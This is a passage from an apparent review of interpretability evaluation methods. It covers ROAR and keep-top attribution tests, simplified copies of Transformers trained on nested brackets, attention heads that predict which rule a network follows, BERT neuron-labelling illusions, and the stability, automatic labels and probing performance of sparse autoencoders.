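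Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running ROAR. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that no operation on a map can add information about the model unless the operation has some other access to the model. Yet one kind of blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant that other researchers designed to reduce the information leaked by the shape of the removed area. A better score therefore does not prove that a map contains more information about the model.

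Blurring a map removes information but can still improve its ranking of the pixels. Averaging several noisy temperature readings also discards information, yet the average is usually closer to the truth than any single reading. If the original maps were noisy, blurring may have improved them. The comparison of random pixels with random rectangles is stronger evidence against ROAR, since neither ranking contains any information about the model. It also suggests that random pixels are too easy a baseline for methods that remove compact regions. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are alongside its ROAR score.

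### Keeping the top features instead

Cai and colleagues propose reversing the test, so that the analyst keeps the highest-ranked features, removes the rest and retrains. High accuracy then counts in the explanation's favour. They compared both tests on handwritten digits and on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR10 and STL10, with 90 percent of the pixels removed each time:

| Data and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
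|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| Digits, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR10, top 90% removed | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR10, top 10% kept | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10, top 90% removed | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL10, top 10% kept | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

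On the digits, Integrated Gradients is the worst method by the first test and the best by the second, although both tests use the same attributions. Either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels is enough for an accuracy of at least 97 percent. On the photographs, accuracy is slightly higher with SmoothGrad's lowest-ranked pixels than with its highest-ranked ones. Cai and colleagues regard such a result as a sign that a method may confuse evidence for a class with evidence against it.

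Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels instead of removing them, but rejected this test because most methods got similar scores. On ImageNet, it reversed the ROAR ranking. With the top 10 percent of pixels kept, accuracy was 71.0 percent for Guided Backprop, 70.4 percent for Integrated Gradients, 63.6 percent for random pixels and 53.4 percent for VarGrad using the gradient. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR looked better at telling methods apart because Hooker and colleagues mixed methods that give negative scores with methods that don't. The shape of the kept area may also matter, since scattered pixels preserve a rough view of the whole picture.

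Keeping features does not solve the bank's problem, because a model retrained on the job alone is as accurate as one retrained on the account alone. It also makes leaks more dangerous. A leak raises accuracy, which in ROAR makes an explanation look worse than it is. When features are kept, high accuracy is the goal, so a leak makes the explanation look better than it is. For this reason, Jethani and colleagues avoided training their evaluator on selected pixels. Some of the 99 percent for Integrated Gradients could come from such a leak.

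Cai and colleagues support their test partly by noting that it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expect from theory. This is weak support, because such a test should help establish whether the method deserves its reputation. When Integrated Gradients did barely better than random on SwinT, a Transformer for images, they looked for the fault in the method and gave a plausible reason. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two features equal, so both get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

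### The cost of retraining

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including those for the keeping test, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. They also needed an attribution for every training image, while a deletion test needs them only for test images. Integrated Gradients takes 25 gradients per image in their set-up, and averaging over 15 noisy copies raises this to 375, or about 500 million gradients for ImageNet. Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods with less demanding tests but ran ROAR on only two because of the computation required. Madsen and colleagues consider ROAR infeasible for slow methods such as SHAP, and difficult for large language models.

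To reduce computation, Cai and colleagues briefly train the original model further on some of the altered data. In the version that needs the least, they adjust only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a class. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes through it, this takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the model that the attribution explains, because the earlier layers don't change and so cannot learn to use new features.

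However, adjusting only the last layer leaves much of the distribution shift in place. With a random 90 percent of ImageNet pixels removed, a ResNet-50 adjusted this way reached 13.0 percent accuracy. In Hooker and colleagues' slightly different set-up, accuracy was 0.5 percent without retraining and 63.5 percent with full retraining. A low score after adjusting only the last layer may therefore again reflect how unusual the images are. Comparison with random pixels helps. With only their top tenth of pixels kept, Integrated Gradients reached 24.7 percent and a smoothed version of it reached 35.6 percent. But each method keeps a different pattern of pixels, and some patterns may be closer than random dots to the images the original layers were trained on.

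## Simplified copies of Transformers trained on nested brackets

ROAR and similar tests remove parts of a model's input. Researchers can also simplify what happens inside a network. For example, they might reduce 32 internal numbers to two, plot those two and notice that the points group by some property of the input. This in effect replaces the network with a simplified copy that uses only those two numbers, but a researcher who only looks at the plot never runs that copy. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran such copies and compared them with the original networks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

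### Brackets and attention

Most of the experiments use Dyck languages, which are sets of correctly nested strings of brackets. With three types of bracket, "([]{})" belongs to the language but "([)]" does not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, which may be far back in the string. Programming languages and human sentences contain similar long-distance links.

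Suppose a string begins "([]{}" and the next symbol is a closing bracket:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | { | } |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The current depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one at position 1, so the next symbol must be ")".

A Transformer can follow this recipe using attention. For each position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It scores each earlier position by multiplying the current position's query by that position's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

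Friedman and colleagues describe a two-layer version of a construction that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand. The first layer takes an equally weighted average over the symbols, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1. After the five symbols above, the average is 1/5, and the network can recover the depth from this value. The second layer uses depth in its queries and keys, so each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth.

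### The networks and their test strings

Friedman and colleagues used strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They trained two-layer networks on 200,000 strings, from three random starting points. Each layer had one attention head, with 32 numbers in each key and query. They scored the networks only on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their matching opening brackets.

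They then made test sets of 20,000 strings each. A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their type, so "()[]" and "{}()" have the same structure.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original networks |
|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, with other bracket types | 100% |
| Structures not seen in training (one set of up to 32 symbols, one of longer strings) | nearly 100% |
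| Strings that reach a depth of 10 to 20 | about 75% |

When plotted, the second layer's keys and queries pointed in different directions for different nesting depths, which suggested that the networks had learned something close to the handwritten recipe.

### Three ways to simplify attention

Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second layer and left the rest of each network unchanged. Two of their methods need data, so they collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings.

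Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction that accounts for the most of the total squared length of these keys and queries, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The simplified copy keeps only the part of each key and query that lies along the first few directions. Clustering groups similar keys, does the same for the queries, and replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.

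The other method, one-hot attention, needs no data. It gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. Softmax has a temperature setting that controls how evenly it spreads the weight, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives one-hot attention by lowering that temperature to zero. The method is a natural choice for Dyck languages because earlier researchers had found that the last layer of networks trained on them puts almost all its attention on a single bracket.

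Friedman and colleagues measured how closely each simplified copy's predictions matched the original model's. They also compared the two models' attention weights using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical weights and grows as the weights differ more.

### Stand-ins that do worse than the network

On structures seen in training, a simplified copy that kept only four of the 32 SVD directions made the same prediction as the original network almost 100 percent of the time. On unseen structures, the original networks were still almost always right, but the copies often disagreed with them. Copies made by clustering showed the same pattern. Testing only on seen structures would therefore wrongly suggest that four numbers per symbol explain the layer, and judging the networks by their copies would underestimate how well they generalise.

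This does not contradict the theory that models from a small set have less room to fit chance patterns in the data, because that theory concerns a simple model fitted to the data from the start. Here the analyst has cut parts out of a network that relied on all of them.

When the simplified copies made mistakes on short strings with unseen structures, they usually attended to a position before the correct one and an even number of places away. Matching brackets always have an even number of symbols between them, so the copies preserved this coarse regularity but not the exact depth. On deep strings, a copy with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. When the original gave a wrong answer at a shallower depth, both tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low, but beyond depth 10 their mistakes differed. The copy could therefore help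 explain the original's errors at familiar depths but not at new ones.

The result for unseen structures is weaker evidence of a problem with distribution shift than it first appears. Even ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 structures, so almost all the structures in a fresh sample from the training source are new. Friedman and colleagues also tested on such a sample, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures. Testing on ordinary held-out data would therefore have revealed the fault. An analyst would miss it only by testing on strings with familiar structures, all of which had 30 symbols or fewer. The deep strings are a real distribution shift, because the training source never produces strings nested more than 10 levels deep.

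### A stand-in that does better than the network

The copy with one-hot attention closely matched the original model on every test set except the deep strings. On those, it was slightly more accurate than the original, particularly at the greatest depths, so anyone using it to predict the original's behaviour would overestimate how well the original generalises.

The difference comes from how softmax spreads attention. Suppose the correct bracket scores 5 points more than every other position. With 20 other positions, softmax gives it e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88 percent of the weight. With 200 others, it gets only 43 percent, and the output is mostly an average of irrelevant symbols. One-hot attention gives the correct bracket 100 percent in both cases. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every softmax weight must shrink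 in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows.

Dilution is probably only part of the cause. In Friedman and colleagues' charts, the keys for unseen depths were also closer together than those for familiar depths, which would reduce the correct bracket's lead over the others. Their error analysis supports the general explanation. In some deep strings, the original model gave its highest weight to the correct bracket but still failed because too much weight went elsewhere. For those strings, "the network attends to the matching bracket" would correctly describe where the highest weight went but would poorly predict the model's answer.

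The copy with one-hot attention stayed faithful to the original model on unseen structures but not on deeper nesting, so passing a test on one kind of unfamiliar data does not guarantee faithfulness on other kinds.

### Predicting the next character of computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment on a more practical task. They trained three networks to predict the next character in Java functions, using about 200,000 functions with brackets nested at most three deep. Each network had four layers with four heads each, and 64 numbers in each key and query. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the network's prediction stayed the same. They considered only characters that the original network had predicted correctly, so any changed prediction was an error by the simplified network.

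Fidelity was higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every number of directions tested. On Java functions with deeper brackets, fidelity showed no clear drop. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text often reveals the type of bracket, so a network doesn't need precise attention. When they randomised the bracket types, the gap grew somewhat, which fits this explanation.

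The loss also depended on what the network had to predict. It was small for spaces and for reserved words such as "return", which the network can often predict from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, which require the network to find one particular place in the text.

When one notable head was reduced to 16 of its 64 directions, the network still made the same prediction as before for 75 percent of the characters in repeated names in Java, but for as few as 61 percent in an unseen language. This head seems to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. For example, if a function has already used the name "total" and now contains "tot", the mechanism would predict "a". The discarded directions apparently mattered more for this copying in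 unseen languages.

An analyst would have had some warning in this case, because 75 percent is already a poor score on familiar code. Most heads lost much less. Simplifying one head at a time may also understate the problem. Explanations often cover a whole circuit, and Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying all its parts together could produce larger gaps.

### Why a weak direction can matter

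SVD keeps the directions that account for most of the squared length of the keys and queries, which need not be the directions that the network needs most. In an invented example, a network represents depths 1 to 4 with two numbers. The first is 12 for even depths and −12 for odd ones. The second is 2 for depths 3 and 4, and −2 for depths 1 and 2. To find the open bracket at depth 4, the network uses the query (12, 2):

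| Depth of open bracket | Key | Score | Attention | Score without the second number | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (12, 2) | 148 | 99.97% | 144 | 50% |
| 3 | (−12, 2) | −140 | 0% | −144 | 0% |
| 2 | (12, −2) | 140 | 0.03% | 144 | 50% |
| 1 | (−12, −2) | −148 | 0% | −144 | 0% |

If the four depths are equally common, the second number accounts for only 2.7 percent (4/148) of the total squared length, so SVD discards it first. This does no harm in strings with at most two levels, because at most one open bracket has an even depth and at most one has an odd depth. In a string with four levels, the stand-in cannot distinguish depth 4 from depth 2, so its errors are off by two levels, as are many of the real stand-ins' errors.

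Networks represent some features much more weakly than others of equal importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32 yes/no inputs to give two answers. One answer copied an input, and the other was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of "yes" values. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variation in its last internal layer. A chart of the two directions in which that layer varied most showed two clusters, which depended only on the easy answer, so the chart didn't reveal that the network had also computed the harder one.

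Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard answer first, the gap narrowed but did not close. They also warn that some combinations of network and task weaken or reverse the bias, so an analyst cannot apply a fixed correction. The follow-up *Representation biases* (2025) argues that such charts can still give some understanding, since the easy features affect behaviour. But to measure how strongly the network represented the hard feature, the researchers had to know every form the feature could take, and an analyst of a real system usually does not know this.

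Friedman and colleagues propose this imbalance as one explanation of their results, but they did not test it directly by restoring individual weak directions and checking whether fidelity recovered.

### Whether broader data would help

They also consider another explanation, that the analyst fitted the simplification to too narrow a set of inputs. A clustering based only on depths up to 10 has no group for depth 15, so including deeper strings should help. Another experiment is consistent with this. They trained networks to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, then tested them on new combinations with the verb "jump", which had appeared in training only on its own. The simplified copies lost no noticeable fidelity. Earlier researchers had found that networks that succeed at this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would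 already suit it. On commands longer than those in training, the copies showed a small but consistent loss of fidelity.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* provides stronger evidence for the value of new data. When language models receive inputs from a new source, their most active internal directions rotate away from those the explainer was fitted to. Turning the explainer towards the new directions made it at least as faithful as retraining it on the new data. The method requires the model's internal activity on some inputs from the new source, but not the correct answers for them. Because the analyst must already have those inputs, the method can repair an explanation after a shift but cannot show in advance how the model will behave.

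More data will not fix every simplification. In the invented example, the data used for SVD already included all four depths in equal numbers, but SVD still discarded the second number, which separated depth 4 from depth 2. The analyst could instead keep the directions whose removal changes the most predictions, but this also requires deep strings, because removing the second number changes no predictions on strings with two levels. One-hot attention uses no data, so broader data cannot improve it.

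*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) claims more generally that no explanation simpler than the model can stay faithful under every distribution. Suppose a simplified copy disagrees with the model on 1 percent of the inputs used to fit it. If a fifth of later inputs are ones on which the two disagree and the rest come from the original distribution, the disagreement rises to 0.8 × 1 + 20 = 20.8 percent, although the model has not changed. An analyst can choose data that cover the inputs she expects, but the remaining errors may become common if she is wrong.

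### Predicting which rule a network will follow

A more hopeful result comes from 270 bracket classifiers trained by Li and colleagues. On unfamiliar strings, some classifiers followed a counting rule and others followed a nesting rule. They had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

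To predict a network's rule, they looked at its attention when it reached the end of a familiar string and gave its answer. A position violates the nesting rule if more brackets have closed than opened up to that point. In the string "())(((", only the third position is a violation:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings minus closings | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
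| Attention (invented) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or gives every violation less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions. They predicted that any network with such a head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

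Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer for more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Only 68 percent of the networks that did so had a hierarchical head, so looking for such a head would miss about a third of them. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

The 96 percent figure may overstate how well the method works, since most two-layer networks leaned towards nesting anyway. Li and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, which measures how well the hierarchical heads rank nesting networks above the others. They compared these heads with two other predictors. One used five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, with no reference to nesting. The other used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay.

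| Predictor | New networks trained with familiar settings | New networks trained with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

An engineer who has already tested networks with the same settings would thus predict better from the settings than from the attention patterns. The patterns help when the settings are new, though an AUC of 0.73 means many mistakes. The general statistics did at least as well as the readable pattern, so accurate prediction doesn't require a pattern that a person understands.

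Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, so "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main auxiliary" gave the same question. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

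In 59 of the 79 networks, at least one early head consistently attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76 percent favoured the main-auxiliary rule on unfamiliar sentences, and those networks made up 85 percent of all the networks that did. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 with such a head favoured the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Such a head is a useful sign that a network will favour the rule, but two thirds of all the networks favoured it.

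### Prediction without the mechanism

Heads that predict which rule a network follows do not necessarily implement that rule. In the 59 question-forming networks, Li and colleagues replaced the predictive heads' attention with equal or average weights. The networks' preference for the main-auxiliary rule changed by less than one percentage point on average, and they still handled every familiar sentence correctly. Other heads may have compensated, so the experiment does not prove that the predictive heads play no part.

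In the bracket classifiers, Li and colleagues found two main types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. When the researchers made attention uniform, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often, while those with sign-matching heads followed it more often.

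This result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a real prediction requires, making attention uniform tended to reduce nesting for both types. This may be because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. An accurate description of these heads on familiar strings would therefore not have held on unfamiliar ones.

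### Why the two results are compatible

Friedman and colleagues require much more of an explanation than Li and colleagues do. The simplified copy has to match the original network's answer on each new input, and even a small loss of precision can change which bracket the copy selects. Li and colleagues only try to tell which of two known rules a network mostly follows, and they estimate how reliable their indicator of this is from many networks whose behaviour they have already tested. A coarse pattern may be enough for that, even if it leaves out most of the calculation.

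An analyst looking at a chart of a few directions from one of Friedman and colleagues' networks could rightly conclude that the network matches brackets by depth, and might guess that it would cope with some deeper strings. But the chart would not show that the network succeeds at depth 12 in cases where the simplified version fails. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict precisely where the network would place unseen depths without working out how its earlier layers compute depth.

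Li and colleagues also keep the whole network and look for a sign of the rule it follows, whereas a simplified copy works only if the analyst has kept everything the network needs. A sign can be reliable without being part of the mechanism, as long as the two tend to develop together in training. That link is a fact about a particular collection of networks, so it may not hold for networks trained differently.

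*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports that internal features with a causal role were better than features chosen without regard to causes at predicting whether a language model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings, which show that a sign can be predictive without a demonstrated causal role, but not that it predicts better than a sign with one.

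*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates attention as failing all three of its standards for scientific explanations, including the ability to predict. The bracket and question experiments are exceptions, but they used small networks and two rules that the researchers knew in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit for large language models. They asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

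## Neurons and sparse autoencoder latents named from example texts

To find out what one part of a language model does, researchers often read the texts that make it most active. If those texts have something in common, the researchers name the part after it. The name then depends on a few examples from one collection of texts and may not fit any other collection.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a clear case. BERT turns a sentence into 768 numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron in its last layer. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources and read the ten sentences from each source that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the sources looked like this:

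| Source | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The network was the same each time. Someone who read only the Quora sentences would have called 221 a neuron for song meanings.

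Other neurons behaved similarly. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The readers also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which combine all 768 activations with random weights. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent a concept.

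### Global and dataset-level directions

A map shows how one direction can seem to have several meanings. In Italy's northernmost towns most people speak German, while Norway's northernmost towns are mostly fishing ports. Each list of towns is consistent, but neither shows what north is. A reader with only the Italian list might conclude that "north" means German-speaking, and a reader with only the Norwegian list might conclude that it means fishing.

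Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, as cold weather does on the way north in the northern hemisphere. A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie, as German does on the way north through Italy. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept increases.

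To look for such directions, they sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each common word appeared in each group. Within a single source, the count rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs did so in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four sources at once, so BERT does have global directions, but most of the directions visible in one source are not global.

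Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of the illusion. First, each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's activations. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Third, the readers differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 0.56 per direction and another 1.6. The practical advice is to check every interpretation on several datasets.

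### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, it cannot give each concept a neuron of its own. It may instead represent each one as a direction across many neurons, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to find these directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

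z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z)

h is the list of numbers inside the language model at one position in a text. The encoder, in the first line, turns h into a much longer list z, and each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The function σ keeps most entries at zero, for example by setting negative values to zero or by keeping only the 64 largest. The decoder, in the second line, approximates h by adding up one fixed direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation. These directions form the SAE's dictionary. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus, in some versions, a penalty for using many latents. Many papers call latents "features", although they are not inputs to the model.

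In an invented example, h has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for Japan, (0, 1) for cooking and (0.6, 0.8) for Japanese cooking. A recipe for ramen gives h = (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild this exactly as 3 × Japan + 4 × cooking, or as 5 × Japanese cooking. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the activations, it is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Training therefore favours the second, which leaves the Japan latent at zero on a text about Japanese food.

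Latents in real SAEs can also stay inactive on text that fits their names. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a latent for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that adding an adjective to a prompt containing a noun can switch off latents that were active on the noun.

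### Automatic labels

*DECODE* (2026) gives the typical size of an SAE as 16,384 to 262,144 latents, too many for people to name by hand. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to run the language model on a large body of text, collect passages that activate a latent and ask another language model to summarise what they share. The label's score depends on how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent will be active. Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled neuron 221 from example passages in the same way, but with human readers instead of a language model. If all the passages come from one source, the label can fail on text from other sources, as it did for neuron 221.

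Even within one source, a label can describe every example correctly and still be wrong about the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent with the existing label "third-person singular verbs" that did not activate on texts written to fit that label. The latent responded to the verb "Hates" in film titles, so the label was true of the examples but far too broad. Another label, on the website Neuronpedia, referred to web development instructions in general, while the latent responded to the programming language Dart.

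A label can also describe a broader concept than the latent detects. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new passages similar to those that activate a latent, and people could not tell the new passages from the originals. Many latents with a clear meaning often failed to activate on the new passages. The problem grew as SAEs got wider. This fits the ramen example, since a wider SAE has more specialised latents that can activate in place of general ones.

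A high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the language model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on Transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained labels that scored well. SAEs may still extract learned features from trained networks. *DECODE* identifies the lack of a list of correct labels as a basic obstacle to checking the method.

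### Different seeds and different training texts

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random seed, which determines its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a counterpart in the other and counted the two latents as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This criterion is loose, but latents rarely meet it by chance because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles.

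By this measure, two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents for the small language model Pythia 160M and 30 percent for the larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent's nearest match in the second SAE responded to single characters inside words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a network's activity, but not a complete list of the concepts the network uses.

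Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. This figure is not directly comparable with the lower ones, because the study used a different model and required only the decoder directions to match. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared mattered little individually, because removing four times as many of them as of the stable latents did much less damage to the reconstructed activity and to the model's predictions. Their labels also tended to describe surface details, and 39 percent contained the word "substring", compared with 11 percent of the labels for stable latents.

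As a group, however, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of the network's activity in every run, so they were not simply noise. Each run divided that region differently. In the ramen example, one SAE could describe the plane with latents for Japan and cooking, while another could describe the same plane with latents for cooking and Japanese cooking.

The choice of training texts has a more predictable effect. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studies the refusal direction, a direction in a chat model's activity associated with refusing requests. For the same model, an SAE trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few meaningful latents, but one trained on chats did better. Web pages contain few examples of a chatbot refusing a request, so training on them does little to encourage a latent for refusal.

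### Probes on a few latents and on all activations

Researchers can test latents more objectively by using them to detect a property of texts whose correct labels are already known. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal activity, h. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in h. A sparse SAE probe first converts h into latents, selects the few that differ most between texts with and without the property, and gives weights only to those.

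A sparse probe may be easier to read, and because it uses few latents, it has less room to fit accidental patterns in the training texts. But it may also miss cases. Suppose a probe for texts about Japan uses only the Japan latent from the invented example. It works on texts about Japanese railways, where that latent is active, but misses the ramen recipe. A linear probe that checks whether the first number in h is above 1 detects both.

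In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with probes on the full activations across 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used five baseline methods on the full activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its AUC on test data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents to the set of methods improved the test score.

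With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, but they found no average benefit with few training examples or with very unequal numbers of yes and no examples. Wrong labels in the training data make validation scores unreliable, so for that condition they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

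This comparison sets a high standard, because a method can be useful without beating the best of five others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* therefore gives better evidence against using SAE probes for these tasks than against latents containing meaningful information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that probes on five latents did only 3 to 8 percent worse when the SAE was trained with either its encoder or its decoder frozen at random starting values than when it was fully trained. A good score from a sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.

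### Spurious latents or latents that do not carry over

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes under distribution shift, using eight datasets. They translated the texts for three tasks into other languages, and for another three they altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two datasets were harder versions of tests for grammar and logical relations. The SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression when both were tested on 300 shifted examples per task.

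They considered two possible causes. The probe might use spurious latents, which are linked to the answer only by accident in the training texts. Or its latents might be relevant but fail to respond to the same concept in the new texts.

To test the first possibility, they took three tasks on which the SAE probe had done badly and selected the eight latents that best separated the training classes. One language model labelled each latent, and another, o1, ranked the labels by relevance to the task, placing latents that looked spurious last. On two tasks, removing all but the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, all eight latents seemed necessary.

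These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, which points to the second cause. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the shifted version translated them into French. A single latent, number 122774, had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, a loss of 0.35, while pruning had gained 0.024 on this task. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active in all of them than in English, and inactive in French.

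The pruning test is limited because o1 judged the latents by their labels, which can be wrong. For example, the latent that best identified texts about Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. A ranking by labels could remove such a latent and keep a worse one. The evidence for "living room", however, does not depend on labels, because the researchers measured the latent's activity directly. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would fit every English example, but a reader could not tell from it that French was a problem.

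### Uneven transfer on harder concepts

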